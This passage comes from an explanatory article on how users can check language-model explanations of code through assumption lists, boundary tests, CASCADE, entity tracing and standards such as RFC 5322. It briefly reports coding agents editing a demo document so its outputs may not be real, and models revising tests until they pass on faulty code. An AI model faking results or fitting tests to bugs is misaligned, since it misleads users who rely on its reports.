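A perfect list scores 1, and both invented and missed assumptions lower the score. Wu used two definitions of a match. The lenient one only requires two assumptions to be in the same category, so "the list is not empty" could match "the numbers are positive". The strict one also requires the two descriptions to refer to the same decision.

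| Method | F1, same category | F1, same decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |
| Two open models combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B alone | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite alone | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| Reading only the code's comments | 0.225 | 0.079 |

Wu's headline result is the 0.816 for the two open models combined, but a fixed answer would do just as well. Suppose a program never looks at the code and lists one assumption from each of the four common categories for every task. It would list 4 × 180 = 720 assumptions. By the percentages above, about (0.86 + 0.81 + 0.76 + 0.75) × 180 ≈ 572 of them would match, which gives

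F1 = 2 × 572 / (720 + 676) ≈ 0.82

This calculation uses Wu's figures but is not in Wu's paper. The lenient score is therefore very weak evidence of whether a model has understood a particular program.

The strict scores are more informative, since a fixed answer couldn't include the actual decisions. A score of 0.66 means that about a third of the assumptions, averaged over the two lists, had no match. The strict scores are approximate, though, because a program used similarity to decide whether two descriptions meant the same thing. Its results matched human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs.

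Wu warns that GPT-4o's scores may be inflated, because GPT-4o also wrote the reference list, using the same prompt. This means the scores also measure GPT-4o's consistency. When it listed the assumptions in the same code again, the new list matched the old one with a strict F1 of only 0.81. Some of the difference may come from scoring errors or from corrections to the reference list, but a user who asks twice can still expect two somewhat different lists.

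Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the 111 reference assumptions that GPT-4o had listed for the 30 new tasks. They initially agreed on whether 110 of them were valid and eventually removed two, so nearly all were real assumptions. But the developers did not compile lists of their own, so the check doesn't measure how many assumptions GPT-4o missed. Nobody checked the other 567 assumptions by hand.

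How one asks makes a considerable difference. In preliminary tests on the 30 new tasks, Wu compared four prompts:

| What the prompt asked for | F1 |
|---|---|
| A plain list of assumptions | 0.41 |
| Questions the model would ask before coding | 0.37 |
| Reasoning, then a list | 0.56 |
| AssumptionMiner's two phases | 0.59 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from having the model reason about the code before it lists its assumptions, and little from the structured records. The low score for questions is only weak evidence that they were bad, because the scoring counts a good question as an error if it is about something the code never had to decide. With only 30 tasks, small differences could be due to chance.

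Some of the errors would be dangerous if a user believed them. One model listed the assumption "tokens expire after 1h" for code that returned a token and contained nothing about expiry. A reader might think a stolen token would stop working within an hour. In another case, a model overlooked the line `users = {}`, which keeps user accounts in memory, so they disappear when the program stops. Wu observes that models tend to over-specify security when asked to audit code, and suggests requiring them to point to evidence in the code before they list a security assumption. Only three of the seven security assumptions GPT-4o listed matched one of the five in the reference.

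Wu tested only models from 2024, so current ones may well do better. No one has tested whether the lists help developers make better decisions, and Wu leaves that question to future user studies.

### HiddenLens and the meaning of "quickly"

HiddenLens, the tool by Singh and colleagues, looks for assumptions in requirements, before there is any code, and combines stating assumptions with asking questions. It has six layers:

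1. BERT, a small and fairly old language model, picks out words that may hide an assumption.
2. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, reasons step by step and writes a record for each word.
3. A second version of BERT sorts the assumptions into six categories: performance, security, scalability, usability, reliability and domain.
4. Llama suggests three to five specific answers to each question.
5. A human analyst picks an answer, writes another one or asks for the question in plain English.
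6. The tool puts the chosen answers into the original requirement.

The first layer scores each word by how evenly BERT spreads its attention, using the formula H = −Σ α log α, where the α are the attention weights for that word in different parts of the model. The tool selects up to four words whose scores exceed 60% of the highest score in the sentence. Because the cut-off depends on that highest score, at least one word will almost always pass, even in a perfectly precise sentence.

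Each record has four fields: the ambiguous term, the hidden assumption, the risk if the assumption is wrong, and a clarifying question. The risk field would also be useful in explanations of software, because it helps a reader decide what to check first. A wrong value for `MIN_LEN` might let through a few bad phone numbers, while a wrong assumption about `clean` could lead a shop to turn away foreign customers.

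The assumptions can be strangely specific. For the requirement "Doctors can update patient records quickly", the example output includes the assumption that updates take less than 500 milliseconds in 95% of cases. Elsewhere in the same paper, "quickly" implies less than 200 milliseconds, and in the hospital case study it implies less than two seconds. The requirement gives no time limit, so it supports none of these numbers. The clarifying question is about this missing limit. In cases like this, the question is more useful than the stated assumption, because readers can mistake a precise number for a fact.

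Singh and colleagues collected 312 requirements with 847 assumptions and set part of the collection aside to test HiddenLens. Precision is the share of listed assumptions that matched the reference, and recall is the share of reference assumptions that the tool found.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up vague words in a list | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| QuARS, an older tool for ambiguous wording, adapted | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
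| Llama with a plain request | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| HiddenLens without examples | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HiddenLens with three examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| HiddenLens with examples and reasoning | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Picking out words beforehand raised the score of a plain request by only 0.03. Examples added another 0.07, and examples that included reasoning added a further 0.07. This agrees with Wu's finding that models list assumptions better when they reason first.

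The absolute scores are hard to trust. An assumption counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against a reference assumption was at least 0.4. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. By this measure, "quickly implies a response within 200 milliseconds" matches "quickly implies a response within 2 seconds", because five of the seven words are the same. The time limit is the only part that matters, but it hardly affects the score. Singh and colleagues mention the opposite problem, that a correct assumption in different words can count as wrong.

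It is also unclear how many of the 847 reference assumptions came from people. Singh and colleagues call the annotations manual and report good agreement between annotators, but the process they describe includes a script that sends each requirement to a language model and saves the assumptions it returns. If most of the reference assumptions came from this script, the scores partly measure how well one model agrees with another, as Wu's do.

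The final layer can introduce errors. Singh and colleagues present a clean table of rewritten hospital requirements, but a screenshot of their tool's output shows that "Management" in the name "Hospital Patient Management System" was replaced with "retrieval, updating, and archiving of patient data with 99.9% accuracy". The tool had apparently treated the word as ambiguous and substituted the analyst's answer. The questions can also waste the analyst's time, as this one about a word in a product name did.

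### What a list can do for an explanation

Wu's prompt needs only small changes to work with explanations. A user could ask the model to list everything its explanation depends on that the pasted material doesn't settle. For each item, the model would name a realistic alternative, the claim that would then be false and the place to look. For the phone-number function, two entries in a good answer might be:

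| Assumption | Alternative | Claim that would be false | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX_LEN is 15 | It is 12 | The function accepts 15-digit numbers | The settings file |
| `clean` leaves only digits | It keeps a plus sign | The function accepts every number of 7 to 15 digits | The code of `clean` |

This prompt is a suggestion and nobody has tested it. The column of alternatives makes the model list ways it might be wrong. It also excludes propositions with no realistic alternative, which aren't assumptions by the earlier definition. Such a list makes claims checkable. With the table, readers know which two files to open and what to look for there, which they couldn't learn from "Accepts numbers of 7 to 15 digits" alone.

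Asking a model to list its assumptions adds no information about the software, so the assumptions may still be wrong. A model that wrote its explanation without the settings file also writes the list without it, so its value for MAX_LEN is still a guess, even if it writes that it is 95% confident the value is 15.

A model's list of assumptions may also be incomplete. In Wu's test, GPT-4o found 82.5% of the reference assumptions by the strict measure, even though it had written the reference itself. If its misses were independent, it would have about a 46% chance (0.825⁴) of finding every assumption in a program with four. In explanations, the assumptions that a model misses may also be the ones that cause the most trouble. For example, the names `clean` and `digits` suggest that only digits remain, so a model may rely on that assumption without listing it.

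The reader can check for some missing assumptions without relying on the model. `check_phone` uses three names that the pasted lines don't define: `clean`, `MIN_LEN` and `MAX_LEN`. A list that omits any of them is incomplete. This check wouldn't reveal the assumption that the web form blocks letters, because nothing in the three lines refers to the form.

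## How can users test an explanation by running the program?

Language models sometimes write code that calls functions that don't exist, which programmers often complain about. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that this does little harm because the program stops with an error as soon as someone runs it. A false sentence in ordinary prose triggers no error, so readers must read critically and know how to check facts to catch it. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, worries more about code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing, and recommends that programmers trust no code until they have seen it work.

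A user can turn an explanation's claim about a program's behaviour into a test that fails if the claim is false. Without a test, a wrong explanation produces no error. If it says that a form rejects future dates, for example, the reader can go on believing it until someone enters a future date.

### Turning a sentence into a test

Someone who can run a program can check an explanation of it in six steps:

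1. Pick out the behaviour claims. "Rejects numbers longer than 15 digits" is one, but "handles phone numbers sensibly" is too vague to test.
2. Rewrite each claim as an input and the output that the claim predicts.
3. For every limit in the explanation, test a value just below it, the limit itself and a value just above it.
4. Add an invalid input, such as a word where the program expects a number, and an extreme one, such as a huge number.
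5. Run the program and compare its outputs with the predictions.
6. Correct the explanation wherever they differ.

It's best to write down the predictions before running the program. Otherwise it's tempting to reinterpret the explanation to fit an odd output.

Limits deserve the extra tests because they are easy to get slightly wrong, for example by confusing "less than" with "at most". Testing around limits is called boundary value analysis. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* cites a study of a real project in which this method found faults more effectively than random inputs did. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) distinguishes expected boundaries, which come from a specification or an analysis, from actual boundaries, which come from the program itself. Boundary testing then checks whether the two match. A limit stated in an explanation is an expected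 boundary, which users can compare with the actual one by running the program.

### Where MB becomes GB

Suppose a model explains a function that prints byte counts in a readable form, and writes that it switches from MB to GB at 1,000,000,000 bytes. This sounds safe, since a gigabyte is a billion bytes. Step 3 gives three inputs:

| Input in bytes | Unit the claim predicts | Output |
|---|---|---|
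| 999,999,999 | MB | 1.0 GB |
| 1,000,000,000 | GB | 1.0 GB |
| 1,000,000,001 | GB | 1.0 GB |

The function already prints GB one byte below the stated limit, so the claim is false. To find the real limit, a user could start from an input that still gives MB, such as 999,000,000, and keep halving the gap between it and 999,999,999. The gap contains about a million values, so this takes around 20 runs. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* describes a program that can automate this kind of search. The paper lists 999.9 MB as the output for 999,949,999 bytes and 1.0 GB for 999,950,000, and the outputs in the table above follow from these.

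The cause is the same rounding to one decimal place as near the exabyte limit:

999,949,999 / 1,000,000 = 999.949999 ≈ 999.9

999,950,000 / 1,000,000 = 999.95 ≈ 1000.0

The function switches from MB to GB instead of printing 1000.0 MB. A corrected explanation would state that the switch happens at 999,950,000 bytes, because the function accounts for rounding when it chooses the unit.

A less careful test would probably have missed the error. The function prints 500.0 MB for 500 million bytes and 2.0 GB for 2 billion, both consistent with the claim. The claim is wrong only for the 50,000 values from 999,950,000 to 999,999,999, so a random input below a billion has a 1 in 20,000 chance of exposing the error.

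The result also depends on which version of the function the user runs. *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* (Lundblad, 2019) describes how a short answer that Lundblad posted on a programmers' forum in 2010 ended up in thousands of projects. That version chose the unit before rounding, so it printed 999,999 bytes as 1000.0 kB and, by the same arithmetic, would print 999,999,999 bytes as 1000.0 MB. Lundblad considers this a bug and has published a corrected version. All 22 answers on the forum page had the same bug or a variation of it.

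So the claim about 1,000,000,000 bytes is true of the faulty version and false of the corrected one. A model's training data may well have included both. A user has to test the copy in their own software, and even if the test confirms the explanation, the program may still be wrong.

Step 4 also reveals behavior that an explanation of this function would probably leave out. The version in *Automated black-box boundary value detection* accepts negative numbers and prints −10 as "-10B". It's written in Julia, which treats true and false as whole numbers, so it also accepts true and prints "trueB". For extremely large inputs, it gives the error about exabytes described earlier. Lundblad's original, written in a different language, can't produce that error because its input type can't hold a number above about 9.2 exabytes.

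The date function from Akbarova and colleagues' survey is also written in Julia. Given the year 757,576,862,466,481 and an ordinary month and day, it returns a date whose month has 16 digits. Few users will ever need that year, but an explanation that says the function "returns the date for any year, month and day" is false.

### The year-length claim in one line

GPT-4.1's false claim that the year field grows from three digits to four between the years 199 and 200 fits into a single assertion. Here it is in Python, with `make_date` standing for the date function:

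```
assert [len(make_date(y, 8, 5).split("-")[0]) for y in (199, 200)] == [3, 4]
```

The line creates both dates, counts the characters before the first hyphen in each, and requires the counts to be 3 and 4, so neither a model nor a reader has to count the digits. The function returns `0199-08-05` and `0200-08-05`, so both counts are 4 and the assertion fails.

The assertion has its own unstated assumption, that the first hyphen comes after the year. Dates before the year 0 start with a minus sign, so the same code would count zero characters for them. When a test fails, the user therefore has to check whether the explanation or the test is wrong.

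### Which errors a test can catch

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, had three models write descriptions of 180 Java functions. About a fifth of GPT-4's descriptions contained a false statement, as did at least a third of GPT-3's. The researchers sorted GPT-3's errors into four kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Can a test catch it? |
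|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | The description allows every compression method in a list, but the developers support only some | Rarely |
| Reference to something that doesn't exist | The description mentions a function `addOption`, which is not in the relevant code | Rarely |
| Wrong about code the model was not shown | The description says a returned object records where it starts and ends in a file | Often |
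| Wrong about code the model was shown | The description says a non-positive input causes an error, but the function returns "not a number" | Often |

The more common errors were ones that tests can often catch. They include both false assumptions and mistakes, and the user doesn't need to know which kind an error is to expose it with a test. A wrong statement of intent is harder to test, because only the developers know what they meant. An invented function name usually needs no test, since a text search will show that it's missing.

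Kang and colleagues also automated the idea by having a model turn each description into tests, which a program ran on the code. Accurate descriptions passed significantly more of their tests than descriptions that misstated behaviour. They had tried nine other methods on GPT-3's descriptions, including asking GPT-3 whether the code and description agreed, and none had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy.

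### When a model writes the tests

Many users will want a model to write the tests for them. When these tests are wrong, the error is usually in the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, wrote from descriptions of programming tasks. On each of seven benchmarks, roughly 80% or more of the errors were wrong expected outputs, and the rest were invalid inputs. Users checking model-written tests should therefore compare each expected output with the sentence it came from.

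It also matters what the model sees when it writes tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* reports an experiment with 145 changes to three large Python projects. The researchers inserted faults that the projects' own tests had missed, then had a model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of these tests required the faulty behaviour, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. This isn't very surprising, because the model revised its tests until they passed or it ran out of attempts, as such tools usually do. Once a model has adjusted a test's expected output to match the program, the test can't show whether that output is correct.

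Models that don't see the code avoid this problem. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) describes a small study in which five models, given only written requirements, wrote checks for ten real bugs. The checks agreed more with the requirements than with the program. To test an explanation in a similar way, a user could start a new conversation, give the model only the explanation's claims and the function's signature, and ask for tests.

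A model's tests may share its explanation's assumptions. This does no harm if a wrong assumption affects an expected output, because the program will return something else and the test will fail. It's more serious if the assumption affects which inputs the model tries, because the model may leave out the ones that would reveal the mistake.

According to the explanation, the phone-number function accepts 7 to 15 digits and rejects everything else. A test that expects six digits to be rejected would fail, because the program accepts them, and so would expose the wrong minimum. Tests with 7, 15 and 16 digits would all pass. But if the tests are based on the model's assumption that phone numbers contain only digits, none will include a plus sign, and the problem with `clean` will stay hidden.

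The model might also not have the code for `clean`. To make the three pasted lines run, it might write a substitute that removes everything except digits. Then even a test with a plus sign would pass, because it would run the substitute, which is based on the model's assumption, instead of the shop's code.

The explanation assumed that the web form blocks letters. To test this, a user would have to type an invalid input such as `call-me-now` into the form, because calling the function directly would show only that the function accepts it.

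*SolidCoder* (2026), a system for generating code, includes a prompt for making a model try to break a program by finding hidden assumptions. The model has to name a weak assumption about a type, value, structure or relationship, then write a test with an input that would violate it. Users could adapt this prompt to test explanations, but it will help only if the model identifies the right assumption.

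A user also needs to know that the model really ran the tests. *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built* (Willison, 2026) describes Showboat, a tool that coding agents use to build a document from notes and commands. Showboat runs each command and inserts its real output, which would have prevented the invented row in GPT-4.1's explanation of the exabyte limit. But Willison has seen agents edit the document directly, so the output may not be real. Showboat can rerun the commands to check that the results are the same, and so can a suspicious user.

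### Testing documentation automatically

Human-written documentation has the same problem as model-written explanations. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `startsWithAny`, a function in a popular Java library that checks whether a text begins with any of several shorter texts. Its description said it ignored the difference between upper and lower case, but it didn't. The comparison happens in another function, so someone who read only `startsWithAny` couldn't have found the error.

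Their tool, CASCADE, looks for such disagreements as follows:

1. A model lists the testable behaviours in a function's description, usually in the form "if this condition holds, then this happens", and writes a test for each.
2. CASCADE runs the tests on the real code. If they all pass, it reports nothing.
3. If a test fails, the model writes a new version of the function from the description, without seeing the original code of that function.
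4. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new version and compares the results.

The new version is there to limit false alarms. A failed test may only mean that the model misread the description, and comparing the two results helps to tell:

| Real code | New code | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The description and the real code disagree |
| Fails | Fails | The test is wrong |
| Passes | Fails | The new code is wrong |
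| Passes | Passes | The test gives no sign of a disagreement |

CASCADE reports a disagreement only if at least one test fails on the real code and passes on new code written from the description, and no test does the opposite. For example, a test that requires "HELLO World!" to start with "hell" fails on the real `startsWithAny` and passes on the new version. A mistaken test that requires the text to start with all of the shorter texts would fail on both versions.

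Kiecker and colleagues tested this on 71 descriptions that developers had later corrected, and on the corrected versions. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

| When the tool reports a disagreement | Real errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any test fails on the real code | 41 | 27 |
| A failed test also passes on the new code | 17 | 3 |
| In addition, no test passes on the real code and fails on the new code | 15 | 2 |

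The full version of CASCADE was right in 88% of its reports but found only 21% of the errors. It missed most of the others because its tests didn't compile or didn't use an input that would expose the error, so a clean result is weak evidence that a description is accurate.

The 88% also depends on half of the descriptions being wrong. When the researchers made only a tenth of them wrong, which is probably more realistic, 39% of the reports were right. Results on real projects were similar. In nine projects with 7,756 functions, versions of the tool that mostly used an older model found 30 real disagreements and raised 44 false alarms. The researchers considered 13 of the real disagreements serious enough to report, and developers have since fixed 10 of those 13.

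The second implementation filters out false alarms, which is important with thousands of functions. It is less necessary for a user checking a single explanation with eight tests, who can look at each one that fails. Skipping the filter would have raised the number of errors found from 15 to 41.

The new version also can't filter out an assumption that it shares with the tests. Because one model writes both, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. Kiecker and colleagues traced the false alarms they examined in the balanced set to cases where the tests and the new code shared a false assumption about something the description left open. For example, if a description says "rounds the price" and the model assumes that halves always round up, its test and its new code will agree, and CASCADE will report a disagreement even if the real function rounds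 halves another way for good reason.

Such a report can still be useful. In a library for financial calculations, CASCADE tested whether a function named `set_value` returned the new value. The function instead returned the difference between the new value and the old one. The description contained no false statement, but the failed test revealed that it had left out this behavior, which few readers would have thought to ask about.

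### A name that should be unique

An explanation can also describe a rule that the program never enforces. In *LLM2Alloy*, Rashid and Malik (2026) found an example in Flipper, a Python library that uses feature flags to turn parts of a program on or off. Its documentation says that a unique name identifies each flag, but the function that creates a flag never checks whether the name is already in use.

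Rashid and Malik had GPT-4o translate the documentation into Alloy, a formal language for describing how the parts of a system relate to each other. They did the same with the source code in a separate conversation. GPT-4o then wrote tests from each translation.

In Alloy, a predicate is a condition that may or may not hold, while a fact always holds. In the translation of the documentation, the uniqueness of flag names was a predicate, and one of the resulting tests created two flags with the same name and required an error the second time. No error occurred, so the test failed. In the translation of the code, uniqueness was a fact, and none of the resulting tests checked it. GPT-4o had apparently assumed that names were unique, though nothing in the code ensured it.

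The researchers also asked for tests straight from the documentation, without Alloy. All 37 tests passed, and together they covered 68% of the code's branches, the alternative paths a program can take. None used a duplicate name. The function has no branch that deals with duplicates, so even high coverage couldn't have shown that such a test was missing.

The translation into Alloy seems to have helped because it turned "unique" into a separate condition to test. The documentation-based version produced the revealing test in all three of its runs, while the direct version missed the problem in all three. This is only one bug in one library, and all 34 tests passed in the other library that Rashid and Malik tried. A user may get the same benefit without Alloy by looking in the explanation for words such as "unique", "always", "only" and "never", and trying to make the program violate each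 claim.

The failed test also assumes that creating a duplicate flag causes an error. The quoted sentence from the documentation says only that names are unique, and a program could also keep them unique by replacing the old flag with the new one. To find out which happens, a user would have to create the flag twice and count the flags. Rashid and Malik call the behaviour a bug, but they had not yet reported it to Flipper's developers, who might disagree.

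### Searching for a counterexample

Passing tests show only that a claim holds for the inputs that someone tried. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, add a search for inputs that nobody thought of. Their system is for people who have a model write code and want to know whether it does what they asked:

1. A model writes a Python program. Fixed rules translate most of it into structured English, and a model words the parts that the rules can't handle, such as calls to libraries.
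2. The system compares the English with the user's request, highlights lines that may not match it and asks the user about them.
3. The user confirms or corrects those lines, and a model repairs the program.
4. A tool named CrossHair looks for inputs that violate properties the user has approved. If it finds one, the model tries to repair the program again.

A property is a general statement about a program's behaviour. For a sorting function, one property could be that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. CrossHair uses bounded model checking, which treats the input as an unknown and explores the program's possible paths up to some limit. For the byte-count function, a user might approve the property "for every input from 1,000,000 to 999,999,999, the output ends in MB". A test tries one of these inputs at a time, while a model checker searches for any input that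 breaks the property. In principle, it could return 999,950,000 even if nobody suspected a rounding problem.

If it finds no counterexample, the property holds within the part of the program's behaviour that it explored. That is stronger evidence than a few passing tests, but it doesn't show that the property is what the user wanted. For example, a user who approves the property "every output ends in MB, GB or another unit" won't learn where the program switches from one unit to another.

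Translating code into English by fixed rules also keeps misleading names from distorting the explanation. For example, a function named `compute_max` that adds numbers would be described as a loop that adds numbers. Yuan and colleagues examined about 200 bugs in programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and about 200 in programs by Claude Opus 4.7, and judged that 82% and 83% of them, respectively, were visible in such a description. Of the visible bugs, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something open and the model made a plausible choice, such as silently returning a default value instead of reporting an error.

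With the system, the share of programs that passed all of a benchmark's tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark. But the user in these experiments was simulated by a language model that was given the correct solution, which a real user often doesn't know.

The study with real people had only eight participants, half of them with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks that the model had initially got wrong. Each person used four methods, so each method had 16 attempts. The success rate with the new system was between the simulated results for the two models. Participants also rated the system highest for helping them find problems, understand the code and feel confident in using it, but it slowed them down on short tasks. On the long financial programs in the larger experiment, the system asked an average of 86 questions per task with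 GPT-5.4, which few users would have the patience to answer.

These results don't show how much the search for counterexamples contributed, because the researchers measured the effect of removing two other components but not CrossHair. The improvement may have come mostly from the questions.

### Programs that are unsafe to run

One benchmark task in Yuan and colleagues' study is to write a program that deletes every JavaScript file with "jquery" in its name. A user could test the claim "deletes only files with jquery in their names" by running the program on a folder, but if the claim is false, they may lose the wrong files. A test run can also do harm when software sends emails, charges credit cards or controls machinery.

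The usual solution is to test on a copy. For the deletion program, a folder of a few worthless files is enough, if two of them are named `jquery.txt` and `my-jquery-notes.js`. SolidCoder runs its tests in an isolated environment (a sandbox), stops them after five seconds and blocks requests for keyboard input. Rashid and Malik's test for duplicate names kept its flags in the computer's memory instead of a real database.

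However, a copy can behave differently from the original. A real database might reject duplicate names by itself, in which case the in-memory test would fail even though the problem never occurs in the real system. Before relying on the result, a user should check whether the claim depends on any part of the system that the copy replaces.

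## How can users check an explanation against code, standards or a second model?

Users can't always run the program that an explanation describes, because they may have only its source code or a test may be too risky. Running it also doesn't show what it should do, such as whether an email checker should accept an unusual address. In these cases, users can compare the explanation with the code, a standard or the documentation, or ask a model to check it.

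### Tracing names back to the code

In October 2024, Maharaj and colleagues published an automated way to compare a summary with code, the Entity Tracing Framework (ETF). An entity is something the code names, such as a function, a variable or a data type. ETF works in four steps:

1. A parser, a program that splits code into its grammatical parts, lists the entities in the code.
2. A language model lists the entities in the summary. A parser can't do this, because words such as "list" and "while" are also ordinary English. ETF discards any entity that the model made up.
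3. ETF matches the two lists by comparing names. If an entity is in the summary but not in the code, the sentences that mention it count as unsupported.
4. For each matched entity, ETF collects the sentences that mention it, and a model labels the description correct, incorrect or irrelevant.

ETF labels a whole summary hallucinated if even one entity in it is wrong. The summary of `getJobID`, the function that only returns −1, mentioned a `jobStatus` that isn't in the code, which step 3 can detect. It also falsely claimed that the function fetches the job ID from a database. Only step 4 can detect that error, because the job ID does have a counterpart in the code.

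CodeSumEval, the dataset built to test ETF, has 411 summaries of real Java functions by seven models. These are divided into 9,933 samples, each containing some code, one entity and the sentences about that entity. Eight Java experts labelled the samples. In the first round they took half an hour or more per summary, because they often had to search for documentation online. Only 3% of the samples were incorrect, but 130 of the summaries (32%) counted as hallucinated.

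The table shows how well models identified these summaries. Each score is the average of two F1 scores, one for hallucinated summaries and one for sound ones.

| Model | Asked directly | With ETF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.41 |

GPT-4o's improvement looks enormous, but its starting point was very low. A checker that flagged all 411 summaries would score

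½ × (2 × 130 / (411 + 130) + 0) ≈ 0.24

and one that approved them all would score 0.41. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it suggests that GPT-4o flagged nearly everything when asked directly. With ETF, it was clearly useful for finding bad summaries. It was less good at finding the bad description within a summary, with a score of 0.61 on single entities.

### A wrong limit on a real variable

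ETF is much less effective at catching assumptions. Suppose an explanation of `check_phone` includes the claim "MIN_LEN is 7", but the settings file sets it to 2. The name `MIN_LEN` is in the pasted code, so the claim passes step 3. ETF might flag the 7 because it is not in the code, but then it would also flag the 15 in "MAX_LEN is 15", which is true. The model in step 4 has only the same three lines as the model that wrote the explanation, and those lines don't show which number is wrong.

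Maharaj and colleagues saw a similar failure in weaker models, which often approved false descriptions of code that used a function or library defined elsewhere. The models inferred what the function or library did from its name. Even the human experts found such cases ambiguous. A checking model could therefore approve "`clean` leaves only digits" for the same reason the first model assumed it. If the explanation never mentions `clean`, the checking model has no statement about it to check.

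One remedy is to give the checker the missing code. ReFEree, a tool by Bae and colleagues, searches the project for the functions, classes and variables that a piece of code uses directly. A model then checks each sentence of the code's summary for wrong names, wrong types, wrong functionality and irrelevant content. For example, one sentence failed the checks on type and functionality because it said that a function returns a list of the parts of a web address, when the function returns the whole address.

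For `check_phone`, this search would find `clean` and, if the settings file is code, both limits. These would reveal the false minimum and the problem with the plus sign, but probably not whether the web form blocks letters.

ReFEree's scores correlated with human ratings at an average of 0.46 for Python and 0.48 for Java, compared with 0.40 and 0.41 for the best existing method. Without the extra code, the averages fell to 0.40 and 0.44, so nearly all of the gain for Python came from that code. A correlation below 0.5 still means that the scores often differ from people's ratings. Bae and colleagues had ChatGPT insert errors into the summaries, and these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

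Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained a small model to mark the words in an answer that the evidence doesn't support. Their code examples are correct bug fixes, some of which another model had altered slightly. The trained model scored an F1 of 0.60 on these. Two much larger models without this training scored at most 0.22, mainly because they flagged correct new code as unsupported. On answers about the output of programming tools, such as which test had failed, the trained model scored 0.72.

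The errors that remained hardest to find included wrong fields and conditions that use real names, the same problem as with `MIN_LEN`. This test mostly covers errors that the supplied evidence can expose, so it doesn't show how well the model would detect a false assumption about a missing file. Neither Kovács and colleagues nor Bae and colleagues used CodeSumEval, so it's unclear how much better their methods are than ETF.

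### What RFC 5322 allows

When GPT-4.1 explained why an email checker rejected `a..b@example.com`, it wrote that the part before the @ sign "is invalid per RFC-5322". A user has to check two claims in this explanation separately: that RFC 5322 forbids the address, and that the checker rejects it for that reason.

The text of RFC 5322 is Resnick (2008), *Internet Message Format*. Its rule about dots is a line of formal grammar:

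```
dot-atom-text = 1*atext *("." 1*atext)
```

`atext` stands for a letter, a digit or one of certain symbols. `1*` means one or more, and `*` means any number, including none. So the text must begin with at least one `atext` character, and at least one more must follow every dot. `a.b` fits this pattern, but `a..b` doesn't, because the second dot comes right after the first.

However, the part before the @ sign can also be in quotation marks, and then the dots can be anywhere. *Valid RFC5322 address*, Viktor's message to a mailing list about email standards, gives `"/../"@example.org` as an address that needs the quotation marks. GPT-4.1 was right about `a..b@example.com`, which has no quotation marks, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that RFC 5322 never allows two dots in a row.

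The second claim is about the program, and the boundary pair alone isn't enough to verify it. The table compares RFC 5322 with a home-made checker whose only rule about dots forbids two in a row.

| Address | RFC 5322 | Home-made rule |
|---|---|---|
| `a.b@example.com` | Valid | Accepts |
| `a..b@example.com` | Invalid | Rejects |
| `"a..b"@example.com` | Valid | Rejects |
| `.a@example.com` | Invalid | Accepts |

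The two rules give different results only for the last two addresses. A user who can't run the checker can trace these addresses through its code. Even if the checker agrees with RFC 5322 on all four, it may differ from the standard on other addresses.

An explanation can also describe a program correctly but misstate the standard. RFC 5322 allows times up to 23:59:60 to allow for leap seconds. If a mail program rejects that time, the explanation "it rejects seconds above 59, as RFC 5322 requires" is wrong only about the requirement.

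Users can also check whether a rule is a requirement or only a recommendation. RFC 5322 requires lines of at most 998 characters and recommends at most 78, so a model that gives 78 as the maximum is presenting the recommendation as a requirement. Standards also change. IESG's *Protocol Action* announces the approval of a revised version of RFC 5322, which IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)* listed as awaiting publication in spring 2026.

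The professionals in the survey by Akbarova and colleagues wanted references to standards. A reference makes it much faster to check an explanation against the standard, but it doesn't help to check whether the explanation is true of a particular program. Even documentation written for that program can be wrong about it, as tests generated from documentation have shown.

### Does the source support the claim?

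Models can do part of this checking. Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, present AutoDoc, which writes documentation for APIs, the parts of a software library that other programs can use. AutoDoc takes its information from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers:

1. It finds forum answers that may be relevant.
2. GPT-4o extracts statements about the API from each answer.
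3. GPT-4o receives each statement again, together with the forum answer, and has to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the statement can be extracted from it. AutoDoc discards the statement if the reply is "No".
4. GPT-4o combines the remaining statements into one document.

This step tests whether a source supports a statement, not whether the statement is correct. In one case, the statement was that loading a large input into a `ByteArray` all at once can waste memory. That is sensible advice, but GPT-4o replied "No" because the forum answer only covered how to create a `ByteArray`. Kou and colleagues report that most of the unsupported content this step removed was true.

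The third step still made the documents more accurate. In a test with ten APIs, 96% of statements were correct with it and 92.3% without it. Given the average length of the documents, that is about 7 wrong statements instead of 14. With so few errors, the size of the effect is uncertain.

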